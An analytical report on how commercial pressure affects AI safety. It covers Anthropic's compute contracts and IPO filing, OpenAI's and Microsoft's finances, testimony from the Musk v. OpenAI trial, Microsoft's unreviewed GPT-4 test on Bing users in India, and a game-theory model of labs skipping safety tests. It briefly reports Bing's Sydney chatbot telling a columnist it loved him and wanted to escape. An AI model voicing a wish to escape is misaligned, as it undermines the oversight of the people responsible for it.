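Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for $413.7 billion, or 80%, of the Reuters total of $518 billion. The rest was a largely cancellable $84.5 billion deal with Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion of equipment from the chip company AMD. The minimums are the better starting point for working out what Anthropic must pay whatever happens, while the $800 billion figures better indicate how large it plans to become.

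Even the minimums are hard to judge because the company's revenue is growing so fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* equates the $417 billion to nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, but at the third-quarter rate it is about six years.

### What four suppliers can demand

The deals' dates and exit terms matter more than their totals. The yearly averages for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the table below are calculated by dividing each deal evenly over its term, but actual payments will start lower and rise as machines arrive.

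| Supplier | Amount | Period | Cost per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | About $11 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $16.5 billion | Only after a similar breach by Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | About $6.8 billion | Only after a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
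| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum amount with Amazon and must pay the difference if it spends less. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would owe another $30 billion and get no services for that money. Anthropic's contract with Google has a similar term.

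SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic, will soon be the most expensive of the four. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, probably in December 2026. Set against the third quarter's sales, the burden looks like this:

- $17.0 billion of revenue over three months is about $5.65 billion a month.
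- $3.1 billion divided by $5.65 billion is about 55%.

Payments to one supplier, SpaceX, would thus equal more than half of Anthropic's sales. That share compares a December bill with summer revenue, however, and would fall to about 37% if sales grew by another 47% in the fourth quarter. The deal is also the easiest to end. After initial periods that finish in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, during which Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion at the full rate. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing with three months' warning.

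The commitments are still growing. Between the September draft and the November amendment, the SpaceX deal grew by $36 billion, the Microsoft deal by $13.5 billion and the Google deal by about $10 billion.

### Can the sales cover the bills?

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that about $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. Four quarters at the third quarter's level of revenue would bring in $67.8 billion. If sales stopped growing, the commitments due that year would therefore exceed Anthropic's revenue, even before it paid any staff.

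Anthropic could survive one such year, but not many. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale adds to that. But nearly half of the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend falls due over four and a quarter years, at roughly $100 billion a year, and the rest comes later. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

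Anthropic's income is much less secure than its bills. Many customers pay for what they use and can leave at any time, and five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also sells through its cloud partners, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that 48% of revenue in those months came through them. Anthropic earns almost all its money from Claude and, unlike Google and Meta, has no other business to fall back on.

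This strongly supports the second link in the pressure argument, that obligations create a need for revenue. Anthropic has signed contracts that it can honour only if it grows several times larger. However, it signed them voluntarily, and says it did so because customers wanted more than it could supply. The contracts now commit it to a plan its leaders had already chosen.

It is less clear who could force Anthropic's leaders to hurry. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the new shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. Amazon has invested $13 billion, but its stake is non-voting and capped at 12%, and it has no board seat. Its offer of up to $15 billion in financing has a more direct effect, because Amazon releases the money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. This rewards Anthropic for building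 capacity quickly but doesn't set a date by which it must release a model.

### Why new models matter so much

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Few other businesses earn such a large share of their revenue from products that new.

Customers who pay by use can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Older models also lose value quickly because cheaper ones catch up. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A lab can keep charging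 more than the free alternatives as long as it releases better models. If it stops, it will end up competing on price while its computing bills stay the same.

But the 80% does not mean that a delay would cost Anthropic 80% of its sales. Suppose a law firm spends $100 a month on last year's model, then switches to a new one and spends $110. All of its spending now goes to the new model, but the release earned the lab only $10 more. If the lab had delayed the release by a month for more testing, the firm would probably have kept spending $100 on the old model. The lab would have lost $10 that month, or the full $110 if the firm had left for a rival.

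Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, which gives a rough idea of how much new models add. If sales would have stayed level without them, the new models added at most $5.4 billion, or about a third of revenue in the third quarter. They added more than that if customers would otherwise have left for OpenAI.

The third quarter also offers limited evidence of what happens when a lab falls behind. According to thezvi, users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Anthropic's sales still rose, but growth fell from 144% to 47%. Lower prices and a summer lull may also have slowed growth, so the quarter doesn't show how much revenue a lab loses when its model is weak, let alone when it is late. It does suggest that customers leave more slowly than the 80% figure implies.

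Managers may still act on the more alarming interpretation, because investors are considering a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and slower growth could lower it by a large amount even if no customer leaves. Some institutional investors argued for $1.5–1.6 trillion instead of the $2 trillion discussed earlier, though their reasons went beyond Anthropic and included volatile markets and doubts about AI spending in general.

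### Safety as a cost and as a selling point

Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic admits in the prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. This closely matches the pressure argument's claim about rivalry, often called race dynamics. Anthropic has a commercial reason to tell investors the opposite.

The same document contains the reply that business customers may choose Anthropic because of its attention to safety. Both statements could be true, since the first is about how good the models are and the second is about who buys them. How far the second offsets the first depends on what kind of safety customers will pay for. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because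 those tests mostly protect people who are not the bank's customers. Customers may therefore pay generously for some safety work, while work on the largest risks has to compete with everything else for funding.

Anthropic's growth plan also strains its safety work. As thezvi reads it, the plan is mainly to have AI build its own successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging "that capability could outpace safety".

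The November amendment made this less hypothetical. Rijo reports that Anthropic now expects it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its published safety framework for handling dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has therefore warned investors that caution could cost them money. But thezvi thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and notes that the company agrees in it to accept outside evaluators but does not promise to slow down unless the whole industry does. A prospectus is unlikely to contain a promise to slow down alone, because lawyers write it to limit what the company can later be blamed for, and a vow to give up revenue would scare buyers away.

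### OpenAI's bills, seen from Microsoft's side

OpenAI does not expect to go public until 2027, so much of what outsiders know about its spending comes from the accounts of companies it pays. Microsoft's are the most useful. It reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter, and about $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026.

At that rate OpenAI would pay Microsoft $40 billion a year. If all of it went on computing, OpenAI would use up its $250 billion Azure commitment in a little over six years. But some of the money is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, so the commitment would last longer. The $40 billion also excludes OpenAI's payments to other suppliers.

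OpenAI's plans have been larger than Anthropic's and harder to determine. At the end of 2025, *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (Asianet Newsable, 2025) put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion, against revenue of about $20 billion a year. At the time, OpenAI expected to lose $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its expected revenue for that year, which implies revenue of roughly $100 billion and costs of more than $170 billion. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a smaller target of about $600 billion of compute by 2030.

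Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. According to the same 2025 article, Anthropic expected its first profit in 2028, but it made a quarterly operating profit two years early.

Comparing the two labs' sales also takes care. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* explains that Anthropic is understood to record some sales made through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI records certain ones after subtracting the cloud company's share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and the second gives $80. The lab receives $80 either way, but the first method makes it look bigger and faster-growing.

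### Has commercial work crowded out research?

As Anthropic's sales grew, the share of its compute spending that served paying customers fell. Tom's Hardware estimates that this share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $1.2 billion in the first period and at least $5.9 billion in the second, rising from about half of the total to about two-thirds. If the need for revenue were depriving research of computing power, the customers' share should have risen.

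Sales paid for much of that growth. In early 2025 Anthropic kept about 2 cents of each dollar of revenue, or some $23 million in total, after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, so investors were paying for nearly all the research. A year later it kept 66 cents, or about $10.7 billion, enough to cover the research computing and leave nearly $5 billion towards salaries and other costs. Anthropic tells investors that it will reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026).

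OpenAI seems to have had a similar balance before its revenue grew rapidly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to answering users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released.

These numbers are evidence against the broad claim that products have displaced research. They can't settle the narrower claim about safety, because "research" here includes training the next model to sell. A lab could spend five times as much on research and give its safety team none of the increase. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single pool and does not disclose how it allocates it. It also says that demand has consistently exceeded its supply, so chips being used to serve customers are not available to researchers.

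Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Epoch AI estimates that research as a whole received most of OpenAI's compute that year, but one safety team could still have had too little.

AI labs can reassign staff faster than chips. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 won over many users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press accounts of internal memos, OpenAI paused its work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, and encouraged staff to change teams temporarily. Competition clearly redirected the company within days. The paused projects were products, and at least two of them were new ways to make money.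 OpenAI put off revenue to protect the quality of its main product, which suggests that competition and the need for income don't always push a company in the same direction.

After a short delay, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on its free and cheapest plans. The business reason is that people who pay nothing still cost money to serve. Advertising can also keep a free version available to people who would never subscribe.

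Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the advertising tests began and explained why in The New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles, but feared that depending on advertising would give the company strong reasons to break them later, when it held a record of what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs.

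## What court records and former insiders say

A lawsuit by Elon Musk made public some of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking when they sought funding, which outsiders could not learn from contracts and accounts. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own gain, and he later accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. For three weeks, lawyers on both sides presented private emails, text messages and diary entries, and questioned many of the people who wrote them.

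### What the jury decided

On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to GeekWire. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose), and Microsoft of aiding the breach. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for his claims, which, according to The American Bazaar, ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

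The jury's verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with the jury and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported its finding.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, built his closing argument on a September 2020 tweet in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". Cohen used the tweet to show that Musk already believed this years before he sued, but Cohen did not concede that it was true. Microsoft therefore won without having to disprove that it had captured OpenAI.

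Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has done so. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports only the announcement, despite its title. Musk's company xAI filed an appeal in July, but in a separate case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That month, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal in the charity case as something Musk had vowed to do.

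### What the witnesses had to gain

People choose their words more carefully under oath than in interviews, and old emails weren't written with a later lawsuit in mind. But the lawyers chose which emails the jury saw. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's side picked messages that made Musk look power-hungry and suggested he had at first favoured a for-profit company. Musk's side tried to show that Altman and Brockman were after personal profit. Neither side had much reason to present routine emails in which someone weighed safety against revenue.

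Nearly every important witness had an interest in the outcome. The table draws on Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, among other coverage.

| Witness | Role | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Co-founder and early donor | Controls a competing lab, xAI |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Musk asked the court to remove him |
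| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Owns a stake worth about $30 billion |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's former chief scientist | Helped to remove Altman in 2023 |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI's former technology chief | Runs her own AI start-up |
| Shivon Zilis | Former OpenAI board member | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief executive and technology chief | Microsoft was a defendant and owns about 27% of OpenAI |

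The most useful evidence is therefore what people wrote or said against their own interest. The record is much better for 2017 to 2023 than for recent years, because the judge barred most questions about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which came after Musk had sued. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony.

Outside court, a group of OpenAI insiders publicly warned in 2024 of what they called a reckless and secretive culture, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Jan Leike had resigned over safety shortly before. People who leave in anger may exaggerate. But the Sun Journal reports that current and former staff also asked AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that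 they could warn the public. If such agreements kept other people quiet, their silence is not evidence that they were satisfied.

### Why OpenAI wanted commercial money

The two sides largely agreed on the need for money. The judge asked Sutskever whether anyone could have made AI powerful without substantial capital. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he answered that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." OpenAI's lawyer cited an email in which Musk had written that OpenAI had no chance of success without investment from a large technology company. The email hurt Musk's case because he was asking the court to undo the company's commercial structure.

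People who agreed on little else say that the need for compute drives a lab towards outside investors, and the amounts OpenAI received support their claim. Big Technology reports that Musk gave $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was about 26 times as much.

OpenAI's founders disagreed about who should be in charge. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk had wanted a for-profit company as early as 2017, if he controlled it, and left when the others refused. International Business Times reports that in early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Sutskever testified that joining Tesla "would kill a dream".

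Altman told the jury that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said of the accusation that he had stolen a charity, "It feels difficult to even wrap my head around that framing." He may well be right that donors would never have paid for the computers, but the founders had turned down at least one other way of getting corporate money because of who would have been in control. The need for capital explains why OpenAI became commercial, but not why it accepted Microsoft's particular terms.

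The most damaging document for OpenAI was Brockman's diary. The Next Web reports that in a November 2017 entry, he acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to its nonprofit form if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry when she allowed the case to go to trial. Brockman was writing for himself, and the entry hurt him, so it deserves more weight than anything he said in court. It shows that OpenAI's leaders were considering a commercial form more than a year before they announced one, and that Brockman saw the conflict with their public position.

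Musk's lawyer wanted the jury to conclude that Brockman was motivated by money. According to Big Technology, the lawyer asked Brockman whether it took $30 billion, rather than $1 billion, to motivate him. The value of Brockman's stake in 2026 gives him a strong reason to remember his motives favourably, but it can't show what he wanted in 2017, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would be worth anything.

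Both Musk and OpenAI's lawyers cited rivalry with Google in court. Musk testified that he helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he distrusted its approach to AI safety, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, which relays Forbes. OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, The Decoder reports. The lawyers made this argument years after the events, and it concerned raising money. It was not an admission that OpenAI had cut safety work to keep up.

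Musk was also inconsistent. He testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But he had earlier told OpenAI that it needed a corporate backer, and he now runs a for-profit lab.

### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft was sceptical at first. In March 2018, more than a year before the company first invested, Scott wrote in an internal email that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open project so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers treated the email as proof that Microsoft knew OpenAI's commercial plans conflicted with its charitable origins. Scott testified that he had been assessing a possible deal, and that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman rather than Musk. Cohen told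 the jury that Microsoft got answers to Scott's questions before it invested. The email does show that a senior executive saw the conflict before Microsoft invested.

Competition with Google helped to change Microsoft's mind about OpenAI. In June 2019, a month before the first investment, Scott wrote an email headed "Thoughts on OpenAI", in which he said he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. Nadella forwarded it to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

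By 2022 Microsoft was also worried that OpenAI would leave it behind. That April, as he considered investing another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella feared that OpenAI would similarly keep the valuable part of AI and leave Microsoft with the hardware. His email was private and written at the time, so it is strong evidence of what he wanted by then.

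In court, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reports. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without. He said Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and in return he wanted access to the resulting technology while Microsoft kept building up its own knowledge. His testimony suggests that after 2022 Microsoft would also have found it very hard to walk away, although accounts of the partnership usually stress how much OpenAI needed Microsoft. Microsoft had good reason to get OpenAI's models into its products quickly because it had given up its own teams' computers, but no email presented at the trial is known to show that connection.

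Microsoft also expected to make a lot of money. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the outlay. The figure matches the cap on Microsoft's profits that the press had reported. According to a footnote, it would rise by 20% a year from 2025:

- After one increase, $92 billion becomes about $110 billion.
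- After four increases, it becomes about $191 billion.

If the cap grows by 20% a year, a patient investor can eventually collect much more, which weakens the argument that the cap gave Microsoft a reason to prefer early profits. Microsoft may still have wanted quick results, but a growing cap would give it less reason to seek them than a fixed cap would.

Nadella confirmed the memo's figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. Quartz (2026) reports testimony that Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship was roughly $9.5 billion. Microsoft's accounts show $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 alone, so the lower figure presumably covers an earlier period or a narrower kind of revenue.

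The defendants replied to Musk that this money made OpenAI's mission possible. Nadella said Microsoft took the risk when nobody else would fund the lab, and that this led to products that millions of people use and to "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Altman had made a similar case well before the trial in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, where he described Microsoft's investment as "necessary capital" and said that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

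The OpenAI nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the value the companies put on OpenAI in October 2025. But under cross-examination, Nadella said he didn't know of any full-time employees the nonprofit had before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open technology it had produced. The defence is therefore much stronger on building AI than on charitable work. Even if the mission depended on the money, OpenAI could still have released a model too early in order to earn it.

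### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Its directors were supposed to be able to do this regardless of what investors thought. beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* quotes The New Yorker as saying that their duty was to put the safety of humanity above the company's success.

The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) retells The New Yorker's account that Sutskever doubted whether Altman should have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than people. Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT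 without telling the directors. According to The Next Web, five witnesses called Altman dishonest, and he admitted under cross-examination to having told "the occasional lie".

California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* also lists worries about safety protocols among the board's reasons. Still, the quarrel seems to have been mostly about honesty, and no witness attributed it to a demand from Microsoft. Honesty and safety are hard to separate in practice, because directors who don't trust their chief executive can't rely on what he tells them about safety.

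Microsoft had no warning. Nadella said he was "pretty surprised" and thought that someone should have called Microsoft first, as OpenAI's largest investor. By the next day he had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new subsidiary to house Altman's team, and he soon offered publicly to hire anyone who left OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. They told the directors to resign and threatened to move to the new subsidiary. Sutskever also signed, although he had helped to remove Altman. Within days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him resigned.

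The board had formal control of OpenAI, and Microsoft had no vote. But the board could not run an AI lab without researchers. Microsoft's offer made the researchers' threat to leave easy to carry out, since they could keep the same boss and colleagues and work for a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Many of them also had a financial interest in OpenAI, which gave them a reason besides loyalty to want the crisis over.

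Rival labs added to the pressure. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, testified that she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Antena 3, rallying staff around OpenAI's largest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce, became an important part of her plan to hold the company together. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. She wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for a fuller explanation, though she also testified that he had at times deceived her. Her sharp criticism of him makes her account of the danger more convincing than an ally's would be.

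The employees prevailed over the board with Microsoft's help. Without it, they might still have threatened to leave, because other labs wanted them. But they would probably have gone to different employers, which is a weaker threat than moving together.

Nadella testified that he was protecting both companies. He feared that Altman or his team might join Google or start a competing company, and said, "We wanted to hang on to the band." The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft". He never got a clear explanation from the directors, suspected "jealousies", and called their conduct "amateur city". When Musk's lawyer reminded him that he had said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology. Redmond Channel Partner's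 *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he said the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company.

Later events make that hard to accept in full. As Altman and others discussed a new board, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI later appointed her. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. This fits the British regulator's finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

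He rejected Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, Google and Amazon. This is the best-documented case of Microsoft using its influence over who would oversee OpenAI. In the released messages, Nadella never asks for a director who would approve launches faster.

### The Bing test in India

The most direct report of a cloud partner bypassing a safety step concerns a test in 2022. The step was a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, which included assessing what the model could do. They set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

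By then, Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on people in India by quietly putting it into its Bing search engine there without the joint board's approval, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and that the users didn't know which model they were talking to.

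Part of the story had come out much earlier. In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before. In Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That statement could be accurate about 2020 but omit what Microsoft did in 2022.

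Microsoft at first denied the account of the GPT-4 test to The New York Times and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. A company gains nothing by inventing such an admission, so the test is now well supported. It is less certain that OpenAI advised against the test, because that claim comes from The New Yorker's reporting. The claim is consistent, however, with an earlier report in The Wall Street Journal. In June 2023 the paper reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because the strange and inaccurate answers might take time to fix. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

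In February 2023, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi gave the company's reason for testing products on the public: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Trials with real users do find faults that engineers miss, and early testers did report problems with Sydney. But a company can run these trials after a review, so their value doesn't justify skipping it. The early complaints also did not prevent Sydney's public misbehaviour a few months later.

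If the reports are right, Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology and could release a model to the public while OpenAI was still urging caution. This differs from the pressure argument, because OpenAI was not rushing to pay its bills. A lab that licenses its models to a partner can lose control of when they are released, even if it has plenty of money. Microsoft's reason for hurrying is less clear. It wanted Bing to take users from Google, but no public document connects that ambition to the decision to go around the board.

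Press coverage of the trial adds little about India but includes a second story about avoiding a safety review, this time with the pressure coming from inside OpenAI. In her recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré, who relays The Verge. Dupré doesn't identify the model or say whether this was the joint board with Microsoft. Murati now runs a competing company, but she was speaking under penalty of perjury about something she had dealt with herself, since she oversaw OpenAI's safety teams as well as its products. Her answer doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review, but it makes it hard to treat OpenAI as the careful partner and Microsoft as the reckless one.

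## What economic models of AI races predict

The trial documents show that leaders at OpenAI and Microsoft worried about Google, but not that the worry made either company less careful. Economists make assumptions about what each lab wants and can do, then work out which choice serves it best given what its rivals choose. Their models show when a lab would benefit from cutting tests and which changes to a law or contract would remove that benefit, though they can't establish that a real lab cut a test.

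### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two labs compete for a prize worth 10, perhaps a few years of leading the market. Each lab either tests its model fully or skips the tests, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react.

- If both labs choose the same, each has a 50% chance of winning.
- If only one lab skips, it wins 80% of the time.
- The risk of a disaster is 1% if both test, 5% if one skips and 9% if both skip.
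- A disaster costs each lab an amount L, whichever of them caused it.

A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 10, minus the chance of disaster times L. With L = 20, the payoffs are:

| This lab | Its rival | Expected prize | Expected cost of disaster | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 50% × 10 = 5 | 1% × 20 = 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Skips | Tests | 80% × 10 = 8 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 7.0 |
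| Tests | Skips | 20% × 10 = 2 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skips | Skips | 50% × 10 = 5 | 9% × 20 = 1.8 | 3.2 |

If its rival tests, a lab gets 7.0 by skipping tests and 4.8 by testing. If its rival skips, the lab gets 3.2 by skipping and 1.0 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both labs skip and get 3.2 each, although each would have got 4.8 if both had tested. This happens even though neither lab has misjudged the danger. A mutual promise to test would not help unless someone could enforce it, because a lab that trusted its rival's promise would gain 2.2 by breaking its own.

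Skipping testing raises a lab's chance of winning the prize of 10 by 30 percentage points, which adds 3 to its expected payoff. It also raises the risk of disaster by 4 points, whatever the rival does, which subtracts 0.04 times the lab's loss from a disaster, L. A lab will therefore test voluntarily only if L is more than 75, or seven and a half times the prize. At L = 80, for example, a lab whose rival tests has an expected payoff of 4.2 if it tests and 4.0 if it skips.

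Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how such a race could lead companies to keep cutting their spending on responsible development until winning was barely worth it, even with all the advantages of being first.

### How liability, reputation and customers change the result

Liability that falls only on the lab at fault can reverse the prediction with a loss smaller than 75. If L stays at 20 but a court would make a lab that skipped its tests pay extra damages after a disaster, a lab that skips alone gets 7.0 minus 5% of the damages. It then prefers to test once the damages exceed 44, which is also enough to make it test when its rival skips. At that threshold, a careless lab would lose 64 in total. A loss below 75 is enough because the lab can avoid the damages by testing.

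The threat of damages works only if the lab could pay them. A lab worth 30 can't lose more than 30, and in this example that is too little to change its choice.

A loss of reputation has the same effect as targeted damages when customers can tell which lab was careless. If an accident discredits the whole industry, the careful lab suffers too, and the loss has to reach 75 to have that effect.

Customers can also affect which lab wins. Suppose enough of them refuse untested products that a lab that skips testing while its rival tests wins 55% of the time instead of 80%. Skipping then adds 0.5 to the expected prize and 0.8 to the expected loss from disaster, so both labs test even with L at 20. The break-even point is a 58% chance of winning. Drug companies, Grey and Segerie's counter-example, are roughly in this position. But customers must be able to tell whether a lab has tested, and they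 must care about the danger the tests are for.

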